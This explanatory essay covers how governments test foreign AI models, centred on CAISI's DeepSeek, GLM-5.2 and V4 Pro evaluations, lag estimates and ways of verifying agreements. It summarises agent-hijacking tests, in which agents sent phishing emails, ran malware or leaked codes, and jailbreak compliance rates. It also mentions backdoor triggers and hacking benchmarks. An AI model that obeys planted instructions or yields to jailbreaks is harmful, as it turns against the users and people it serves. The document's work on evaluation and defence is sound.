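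Buchsbaum and colleagues propose using secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets the developer and the tester jointly calculate a score without the developer seeing the questions or the tester seeing the model. They compare this to a method for confirming that a nuclear warhead is genuine without revealing how it works. Secure computation also prevents the tester from copying the model or tailoring questions to make it fail, although the tester can still write a test that is too hard.

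By submitting many versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise its score, a developer can gradually fit the model to test questions the developer has never seen. Buchsbaum and colleagues therefore propose adding some randomness and reporting only whether each model passed. With *n* questions, testers could then examine roughly n² models before replacing the test.

By their formula, an evaluator who wanted that guarantee would need about six million questions to be 90% confident of passing models at least 10 points above the pass mark and failing those at least 10 points below it. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer might do in practice. But a random test of 400 questions that nobody has seen has a standard error of at most 2.5 points. When each question is a hacking task that takes experts days to write, replacing 400 of them from time to time is probably more realistic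 than writing millions.

Secrecy also prevents the public from checking whether the questions are fair. A tester could publish a digital fingerprint of the questions before the test and release the questions themselves once it stops using them. Anyone could then confirm that the tester hadn't changed the questions after seeing the results. The tester could still choose unfair questions, but their release would eventually expose them.

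### CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing the quality of Chinese and American AI models. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

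#### Performance

The best American model beat DeepSeek's strongest, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. In December 2025, CAISI published scores on eight of the capability tests for most of these models. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known software flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
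| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions on many academic subjects | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Academic questions in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Advanced science questions | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
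| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 outscored V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, by more than 33 points on Cybench but by less than one on MMLU-Pro. In its summary of the software engineering and cyber results, CAISI wrote that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks". On SWE-bench Verified, the best American model scored 66.7% and V3.1 scored 54.8%, so it solved 22% more tasks, a gap of about 12 percentage points.

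The comparison depends heavily on which American model is used. DeepSeek's V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, on every test in the table except the two about hacking. It also beat Opus 4 on science and both sets of mathematics problems. A company that wanted the strongest model had good reason to choose GPT-5, but one that needed to run a model on its own computers might reasonably have preferred V3.1 for programming.

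#### Cost

CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to perform similarly across 13 benchmarks. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, identifies the American model as GPT-5-mini and explains that the comparison counted the cost of completing a task, including retries and tool use. A model with half the price per word costs 50% more to use if it needs three times as many words.

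This is a sensible measure for customers, but the result depends on which two models the evaluators compare. Daily Security Review reports that CAISI chose a smaller American model to match V3.1's performance and acknowledged the limits of the comparison. The finding supports the claim that a cheaper American alternative existed, but not that DeepSeek cost more than American models in general.

#### Agent hijacking

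An AI agent reads emails, documents and websites while it works, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. According to NIST, CAISI measures this risk with AgentDojo, a public set of tests, and with scenarios of its own. The agent gets a legitimate task and simulated tools, then comes across data containing an instruction to do something harmful. CAISI counts the agent as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

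Agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions than agents using leading American models. In simulations, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or stole login details. The ratio alone doesn't show how common such failures were. Ticong reports that in one test R1 tried to send out security codes in 37% of cases, compared with 4% for the American models. In another, according to Daily Security Review, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of attempts, while the leading American model produced none.

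A model's result can also depend on which attack the testers choose. In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, NIST tried 31 public attacks on a separate set of scenarios, then used the one that worked best against each model in the final test. This makes a model less likely to look secure only because the testers picked an attack that didn't work on it.

#### Malicious requests

CAISI also gave the models openly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it may partly reflect training to resist well-known jailbreaks, just as a high test score can reflect training on public test questions. The gap might be smaller with a new jailbreak.

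#### Political narratives

Finally, CAISI compared how often the models repeated claims that it considered inaccurate or misleading and associated with the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models did. The test had 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. Ticong reports that 5% of V3.1's English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers agreed with misleading claims, compared with 2–3% of the American models' answers.

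CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, so these patterns probably came from the model and not from a filter on the company's website. Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) describes a memo on earlier US government tests of DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 that led to a similar conclusion. The Chinese models were more likely than American ones to support Beijing's territorial claims in the South China Sea, and R1 repeatedly referred to "stability and social harmony" when asked about Tiananmen Square.

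### How people used and criticised the report

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, used the evaluation to argue against foreign AI. In CAISI's press release, he said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". In an online post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, he warned against letting adversaries control AI. The article notes that the evaluation left out DeepSeek's newer V3.2.

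Lutnick went well beyond the evidence. CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, from which one can infer almost nothing about a French model or even about other Chinese ones. The word "dominates" fits the hacking results but is a poor description of the MMLU-Pro results.

Eric Hartford, who develops models without built-in refusals, argues in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the evaluation is industrial policy in the form of a technical report. He objects that outsiders can't reproduce the private benchmarks, that the evaluation included no other open models such as Meta's Llama, and that CAISI never tested American models for bias towards the United States. He also thinks CAISI confuses using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, with running the model on one's own computer.

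Some of this criticism is unfair. CAISI did test an American open-weight model, gpt-oss, and keeping test questions private is a standard defence against contamination. Running DeepSeek locally keeps a user's data from the company, but it doesn't stop hijacking, because the attack can arrive in an email the agent reads.

Hartford is right that the report gave no evidence of backdoors or spying. He invites readers to monitor their network while running the model and see that it sends nothing out. This check is useful but could not reveal a trigger that made the model write insecure code. His assurance that the weights are harmless is therefore hard to prove, like any claim that something is absent.

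His objection about missing comparisons is stronger. Results for Llama and older American models would have helped show whether DeepSeek's weak safeguards were related to its being Chinese or were common among open models and those with less safety training. The test of political narratives was also one-sided, since CAISI chose both the subject and the standard for what counted as misleading. A Chinese agency could write 190 questions about American foreign policy and would probably find that American models repeated more of Washington's positions than Chinese models did.

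The clearest Chinese responses came before the evaluation. When Pakistan Today covered the earlier memo, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not responded to requests for comment, and the Chinese embassy commented on AI governance but did not address the findings. In March 2025, after reports that Commerce Department bureaus had banned DeepSeek from government devices, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said that China opposed politicising technology and overstretching national security (Zhou, 2025, *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues*). She objected to motives, as Hartford later did, but did not dispute any measurement.

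### Whether a competitor can be a credible judge

A biased judge can still provide useful evidence if readers consider which result it wanted. Suppose that an honest test identifies the better of two models 90% of the time. When the rival's model wins, a government hides the result with probability *w* and announces a win for its own country instead. An announced home win is then

(0.9 + 0.1w) / (0.1 + 0.9w)

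times as likely if the home model really is better as if it is worse. For an honest government, where *w* is 0, the ratio is 9. It falls to about 1.7 if the government hides half the unwelcome results, and to 1 if it hides them all, in which case the announcement tells readers nothing. An announced win for the rival keeps a ratio of 9 as long as the government publishes any such results, because it has no reason to invent one.

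CAISI has published some results that its own government would not welcome. It scored the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking above GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems and described the model's English answers as relatively uncensored. In 2026, NIST reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than comparable American models. These findings deserve nearly full weight, and they make it less likely that CAISI suppresses whatever its government would dislike.

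Readers can also check much of CAISI's work. The Chinese models' weights and many of the benchmarks are public, so a university in Brazil or a laboratory in Beijing could repeat the Cybench test and publish a different score if CAISI had understated DeepSeek's performance. CAISI is therefore fairly credible on how many hacking tasks a model solved under given settings. It is less credible on cost and political narratives, where the choice of comparison or question can largely decide the result.

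Changing who runs the tests might help. Leicht recommends separating the organisations that run evaluations from those that argue for using evaluations in policy. CAISI is far from this separation, since its press release lists advancing American leadership in AI among its purposes. A government that wanted to persuade foreign buyers could ask several countries to choose the questions together and have a tester from neither competing country run them. It would have to accept beforehand that its own models might lose.

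## Checking claims made about foreign models

A company might tell customers and investors that its model matches a rival's, while a government might tell another government that it is keeping an agreement on AI. Testers can use much the same methods to check both claims, but tests supply less of the evidence about whether a government is keeping an agreement, and a wrong conclusion about that does more harm.

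Investors have a lot of money at stake in companies' claims. According to CAISI, Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and $65 billion by mid-July. Policy analysts also rely on performance figures. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that it was evidence that the American lead was holding and export controls were working (republished by Homeland Security Newswire as *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*). Six months later, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that the gap on a different test had reached a record low and questioned whether the same controls were useful.

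Evaluators can test a released model to find out how well it does on given tasks and what it costs to use. They can't find out what it cost to train without records of spending on chips, electricity and salaries, including spending on failed runs. Test results are also poor evidence of where the training data came from. The White House's science office has accused foreign entities, mostly Chinese, of extracting knowledge from American models on a large scale. Oddly similar answers from two models might support such a charge, but the models might also have learned from the same web pages. The American companies' logs of who queried their models would be better evidence.

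The claim that a state is keeping an agreement matters most to the other state, which may be holding back its own AI because of the agreement. A test can establish that a model exceeds an agreed limit, but a score below the limit is much weaker evidence that the model complies. Ruling out a second model in a secret data centre takes other evidence, such as satellite images and informants.

### DeepSeek's claim about V4 Pro

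CAISI wrote that the benchmark results DeepSeek chose to publish put V4 Pro about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both about two months old. But McGuire quotes DeepSeek's technical paper as acknowledging that V4 "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months". CAISI's own estimate of eight months is two to five months longer than the lag DeepSeek admitted, but six months longer than the one its chosen scores implied.

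CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It gave the models the same agent software and the same limits on how much text they could process, and ran V4 Pro on the settings that DeepSeek recommends. Two of the nine benchmarks were held-out tests: CAISI's own PortBench and the semi-private set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which a few outside parties may have seen. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, with CAISI's overall ability estimate in the last row.

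| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated from part of the test) |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
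| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All five | Ability estimate | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

DeepSeek had some basis for comparing V4 Pro to Opus 4.6. V4 Pro did better on FrontierScience and all three mathematics benchmarks, and came within a point on GPQA-Diamond. But it was 14 points behind on hacking, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. Overall, Opus 4.6 had about three times the odds of solving a given task.

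The gaps between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 were largest on the two held-out tests, as one would expect if DeepSeek had trained on public test questions. But contamination can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was almost as large on the hacking benchmark, which is public. The mathematics scores are also too close to 100% to show much of a gap. V4 Pro may simply be better at answering self-contained questions than at long practical tasks.

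CAISI weighted the five domains equally, so hacking counted for as much as all of natural science. That is a reasonable choice for a government worried about cyberattacks, but a university that wanted help with mathematics would rank the models differently.

#### The price comparison

To compare prices, CAISI looked for an American model that was neither much worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token (a word or part of a word). Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI counted only the tasks that both models solved, so the figures leave out money spent on failed attempts.

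V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini for some kinds of work and more expensive for others because the companies priced input and output differently. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, compared with OpenAI's $0.75. For output, DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million tokens and OpenAI $4.50. For input that the system had recently processed and stored, DeepSeek charged about 1.5 cents per million tokens and OpenAI 7.5 cents.

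Suppose both models use the same number of tokens. A short question with 10,000 tokens of new input and 2,000 of output would cost about 2.4 cents with V4 Pro and 1.7 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. An agent on a long task rereads its earlier steps many times, so most of its input is stored. A task with 100,000 tokens of new input, 2 million of stored input and 50,000 of output would cost about 38 cents with V4 Pro and 45 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

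These are the prices customers pay, and DeepSeek's own spending can't be inferred from them. The Business Times describes a brutal price war among Chinese AI companies, so a low price may partly reflect a thin profit margin or none.

### How scores become a lag in months

A lag is a horizontal distance on a chart of ability against release date. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a post that applies the idea to the Epoch Capabilities Index, takes each record-setting open-weight model and counts the months since a closed model first reached the same score. For a Chinese model with ability θ, released at time t_C, the lag is

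lag = t_C − t_A(θ)

where t_A(θ) is the date when an American model first reached θ. For V4 Pro, t_C is late April 2026 and t_A(θ) is August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, which gives the eight months.

CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro has a margin of error of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, American models gained about 460 points in the eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or about 58 a month. At that rate, 28 points is about two weeks of progress, which is small compared with the disagreements over which tests to use.

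The result is more sensitive to the timing of releases, because the American record rises only when a stronger model comes out. If V4 Pro had done slightly better than GPT-5, the first American model to match it might have been one released in the autumn, which would have made the lag several months shorter. CAISI reduces this problem by drawing a straight line through each country's record-setting models and comparing the lines. When the lines are parallel, the lag is the gap in points divided by the number of points gained each month. But this method assumes steady progress, and recent progress may not have been steady. Opus 4.6 scored 999 in February 2026. If that was the American record at the time, American models gained about 200 points in the six months after GPT-5 and 260 in the next three.

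The lag also depends on the ability being tested. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a six-month-old American model overall but a four-month-old one at hacking. A government worried about cyberattacks therefore had less time to prepare than it would have expected from the overall lag.

### The dispute over whether the gap is widening

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interpreted CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap between the United States and China. It contrasted this with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, where the gap had stayed roughly constant. The Decoder also suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. In its written findings, CAISI states only that American models tend to lead by roughly eight months.

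Both charts could be accurate if one reader measures the gap in points and another in months. Suppose American models gain 30 points a month, later speed up to 60, and Chinese models always reach the same level eight months afterwards. The gap grows from 240 points to 480, but the lag stays at eight months. This can't fully explain a chart with straight trend lines, because straight lines that move apart in points also move apart in months. But the lines are based only on models that set a national record, and there may be too few of these to tell diverging lines from parallel ones. CAISI later measured a six-month lag for GLM-5.2, which does not support the idea that China was falling further behind.

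The scales also differ. The Intelligence Index averages test scores, whereas CAISI estimates an underlying ability that has no upper limit. If the tests were becoming too easy, the gap in average scores could therefore stay steady while the gap in ability grew.

The choice of tests probably matters most. On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its index, in which private questions or answers account for 60% of the weight. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led overall with 58 points, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 46, though Moonshot had yet to release its weights. Privacy may not explain all of the increase, because the company also dropped three tests and removed questions that had become too easy. But changing the tests moved the gap by more than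 most new models do, and in the direction one would expect if, as CAISI believes, older public tests make Chinese models look better than they are.

Artificial Analysis has also started a Progress Index, which uses item response theory, as CAISI does. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses the index to compare countries over time, so any future disagreement with CAISI would be harder to attribute to a difference in scales.

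Some measures still show almost no gap. The Next Web (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3% on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. These percentages don't measure how far behind the Chinese models are in time. DeepSeek's lag on LiveBench depends on when an American model first scored 81.1. Just three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, which fits poorly with the idea that the two countries were nearly level.

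Most estimates in months fall in a narrower range. ChinaTalk put China six to seven months behind in December 2026, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the lag at up to nine months. That difference of two or three months matters in the American debate about slowing down, so anyone who quotes a lag there should also give the date of the estimate and the tests it is based on.

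### Paying someone else to test

DeepSeek has since tried a middle course between testing its own model and leaving the testing to a rival government. It commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to evaluate a later version of V4 Pro (*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, 2026). Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance so that it did not depend on the results.

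These terms remove the most obvious ways for a customer to influence a report. But DeepSeek still chose the tester and could choose a different one next time, so a tester that wanted more work might hesitate to be harsh. A buyer in Brazil could reasonably trust this arrangement more than a company's own figures. A rival government would have more doubts, since the same state could put pressure on both the developer and the tester. Two governments could adapt the arrangement by choosing the tester jointly and paying it from a shared fund.

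### Checking a government's declaration

Under an agreement, a government might declare which model version is its best and what that version scored under named tests and settings. The other side can accept the declaration without checking it, repeat some of the tests, or later examine the model that people are using.

#### Self-reported results

A state's report on its own models gives little confidence when the state has a motive to lie. It can also mislead by omission. According to CAISI, Z.ai published coding scores for GLM-5.2 but none for hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. A company is free to do that, but an agreement could fix the list of tests in advance so that a missing result would be a breach.

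Even an unverified declaration has some use, because it commits the government to a specific claim. A defector with a copy of the real results could then prove that the government lied, which would be much harder if it had only promised to be careful.

#### Repeating a sample of the tests

Inspectors may not have time to repeat every test, but a random sample can expose widespread lying. If a state declares *N* results, of which *k* are false, and inspectors repeat *n* of them, the chance that they pick at least one false result is roughly

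1 − (1 − k/N)^n

If a state declares 100 test results, 10 of them false, and inspectors repeat 20 of the tests at random, they have about a 90% chance of catching at least one false result. If only one result is false, the chance falls to 20%, so a state that lied about just the most dangerous ability would probably escape detection. Inspectors should therefore always repeat the tests that matter most and sample the rest at random.

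Test results can differ from a claim even when no one lied. CAISI reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the points on ExploitBench. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI reported 24% for the same model on the same test. An agreement would need to state how large a difference counts as a mismatch, and the parties could choose that threshold by running the tests several times on a model they both have.

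If the results do match, inspectors can be fairly confident that the state reported them accurately, but not that they give a fair picture of the model. Before testing V4 Pro, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to make sure it had set up the model correctly. The score was accurate, but CAISI's other benchmarks still put the model months further behind than the ones DeepSeek chose. Under an agreement, a state would have the opposite bias and declare the tests on which its model looked weakest, so inspectors would need to add tests that the state had not chosen. Repeating tests also fails completely if the state runs them honestly on the wrong model, because every result will match.

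#### Retesting the deployed model

Retesting partly addresses that last problem. If the deployed version performs much better than the model the inspectors first examined, that model may have been a weaker substitute.

Comparing overall scores is an unreliable way to detect whether a deployed model differs from the one inspectors tested. If a model solves 60% of 400 tasks and inspectors later try the deployed version on 400 new ones, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to 7 points. A substitute that was 5 points weaker would usually escape notice. Inspectors would do better to give both versions the same tasks and compare which ones each solves. Two unrelated models that each solve 60% would agree on 52% of tasks by chance, or somewhat more because both find the same tasks easy. Two copies of one model should agree much more often. This method requires that the developer be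 unable to store the questions from the first test.

Here too, results can differ without anyone being dishonest. Developers often run a model at lower numerical precision to save money. CAISI tested a lower-precision version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to use it for customers, but warned that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results. A developer may also add filters or fix faults after the first test.

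Limited access weakens the check further. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were available, the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted them to a few cyber tests. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, so their estimate was less certain than those for other models.

A close match on many tasks would give inspectors good reason to think that the deployed model is the one they examined, though cryptographic proof would be stronger. Inspectors would learn nothing from this match about a model that the state keeps for internal use, so retesting protects the public from a switch better than it reassures a rival.

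### How many accusations would be false

Suppose that 10% of the parties to an agreement cheat, and that a test flags 90% of the cheats but also 5% of the honest parties. Out of 1,000 parties, the test flags 90 of the 100 cheats and 45 of the 900 honest ones, so a third of the 135 flagged parties are innocent.

The share of false flags depends on how common cheating is, even if the test stays the same.

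| Parties that cheat | Flags that are false | Cheats among parties that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5% | 9.5% |

An agreement between two countries doesn't have a thousand parties to count, so officials have to use their judgement to fill in the first column. American officials who thought China had a 50% chance of cheating would be almost sure of it after a flag. Others who had put the chance at 1% would think a false alarm much more likely than cheating. The two groups could disagree about the same result even if both did the arithmetic correctly.

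Frequent testing also makes it more likely that an honest state will be wrongly flagged at some point. If each test has a 5% chance of a false flag and a state is tested four times a year, the chance of at least one false flag in five years is 64%. If every flag led to a public accusation, the agreement would probably face a crisis even if no state had violated it.

A flag should therefore lead first to a private request for an explanation and a second test. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first, it will flag 81 of the 90 cheats again but only about 2 of the 45 honest parties. Fewer than 3% of the parties flagged twice would be innocent. But repeating the same test would probably repeat a false flag if the first inspectors had misunderstood how to run the model, or if an honest state had just finished a much better model within its yearly allowance.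 So different inspectors should run the second test, using different tasks, and should also look at other evidence, such as records of computing use.

Making the test itself stricter works less well than following a sensitive first test with a careful second one, which catches 81 of the 100 cheats. If testers demanded stronger evidence before raising a flag, they might cut the false-flag rate from 5% to 1% but catch only 70 of the 100 cheats instead of 90. One flag in nine would then be false, compared with one in three before.

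The second test also needs a deadline. A cheating state would gain from delay, and could use the time to prepare a weaker model for the inspectors. The parties could agree beforehand that the accused state must admit the second team within, say, two weeks, and that the other side may pause its concessions if the accused state refuses. An honest state could then clear its name quickly, and a refusal would give the other side a reason to act without relying on a disputed score.

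## Measuring foreign models to warn of threats and steer policy

A government that tests a rival's model without an agreement can still use the result at home. It can warn banks and hospitals about attacks the model makes possible, judge whether limits on chip exports are slowing the rival down, or decide whether its own agencies may use the model. These decisions also depend on things the test didn't measure.

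### The American instructions

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, directed CAISI to look for backdoors, other security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems used in the American economy. It also called for CAISI to compare American and foreign AI capabilities, track the adoption of foreign systems and assess the state of international competition. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, quotes a further instruction to study Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship and, "as appropriate", to publish the results.

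According to the plan, the dangers of American models are probably a preview of those adversaries' models will soon pose, because the United States leads in AI. Tests of American models would then show which dangers to expect, and tests of Chinese models would show how long they take to appear there. But this assumes that Chinese developers follow the same path. If one of them specialised in biology and got ahead in that field, tests of American models would give no warning.

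In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The order assigned duties to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. Later that month, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), his office stressed CAISI's role in identifying risks in Chinese models.

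Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June. Yet CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report and the joint test of Kimi K3 in July, so the ban can't have been complete at first. But the GLM-5.2 report left out political narratives, which CAISI had tested in DeepSeek's models in 2025. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Secretary why CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

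By November the centre had stopped publishing research and had no permanent director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought the arrangement could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

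Officials can use an evaluation result to decide what to buy or which exports to restrict even if they don't publish it. But a hospital has to receive a warning to act on it, and outside researchers need to see the result to check it.

### Warning defenders

The clearest recent example of testing to warn of threats is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. It estimated how long hacking abilities found in closed models take to appear in models that anyone can download. The developer of a closed model can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, but nobody can do this once the weights are public. UK AISI therefore treats the delay as time for defenders to prepare.

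The testers first ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and breaking into websites. Eighteen need only a general technical background, while eight are meant for people with more than ten years in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

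The testers also ran the models on simulated networks, including one called The Last Ones. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model at hacking.

UK AISI concluded that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 well, but V4 Pro's result on The Last Ones implies a lag of more than seven months. The institute gives network tests like this one less weight because there are fewer of them and because a model might stall from poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special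 effort to get the best out of them.

The institute warns that the study covers only hacking and can't support conclusions about other abilities. Health officials can't use a short lag in hacking to estimate how long they have to prepare for models that help with biological weapons. According to a Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cited a virology test on which DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6% and people averaged 22.6%. That result is a reason for concern but doesn't measure the lag in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but didn't check whether the answers were correct.

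#### From a lag to a deadline

Defenders can estimate when an open-weight model will have a dangerous ability by adding the lag to the date when a closed model first showed it. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed a large jump in hacking ability in April 2026. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model would match them between August and November. An organisation that began replacing a vulnerable system in April and needed nine months to finish would be exposed for two to five months. UK AISI cautions that its result can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jump.

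Early results for Kimi K3 suggest different deadlines for defenders, depending on which measure they use. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But K3 reached step 17 on average, close to the 16 steps that UK AISI had recorded for Opus 4.6, a model five months older. On ExploitBench, K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

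A model's price can also affect the threat it poses. UK AISI estimated that a full attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore buy about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Tests that give every model the same number of attempts don't account for this advantage, although repeated attempts don't help if a model can't do the task.

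The preparation time also doesn't help all defenders equally. UK AISI describes it as an opportunity for defenders who can use the best closed models, and some developers limit access to those. A small hospital may have to wait for its software suppliers to find and fix flaws, then install the updates itself. Treating the lag as preparation time assumes that attackers can't use the closed models. If they can get round the safeguards or steal an account, they don't need to wait for an open-weight model to catch up.

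*Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in June, Andrew Strait, an official at the UK AISI, put open-source AI's lag behind frontier models at five to seven months. Financial regulators were then seeking more information about frontier AI. A regulator could use the lag to decide how quickly banks should fix serious flaws. It would be sensible to plan for the short end of the range, because a late fix could let an attacker in, whereas an early one would cost some money and cause some disruption.

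### Judging export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, partly to slow Chinese AI. A natural way to judge the policy is to measure how far Chinese models are behind American ones. The longer the lag, the better the controls seem to be working. In 2026, some commentators argued that the controls were working and others that they had failed, with each side citing a different measurement of the lag.

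Testing models can show how far China lags, but not how much of the lag the controls caused, because nobody can observe how large it would have been without them. If China is eight months behind, the controls set it back five months if it would otherwise have been three months behind, but had no effect if it would have been eight months behind anyway.

Other causes can also hide the controls' effect. Suppose the controls add six months to China's lag, but distillation from American models removes four. If Chinese companies then get better at distillation, the lag will shrink even though the controls work as well as before. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for K3's weakness at hacking, but a test result can only suggest such an explanation, not confirm it.

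Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence attributes China's recent gains to growing expertise and to researchers' skill in adapting models to Chinese hardware, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). If he is right, US export controls on chips may have slowed China at first while encouraging it to rely less on American chips. A single measurement would not show whether the short-term delay was worth making China less reliant on those chips in the long term.

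A new restriction on chips might not affect test results for some time, because a model released today may have been trained on chips bought years ago. Controls can also reduce the number of customers a company can serve or the number of experiments it can run without lowering the score of its best model, so a government that looked only at scores would miss these effects.

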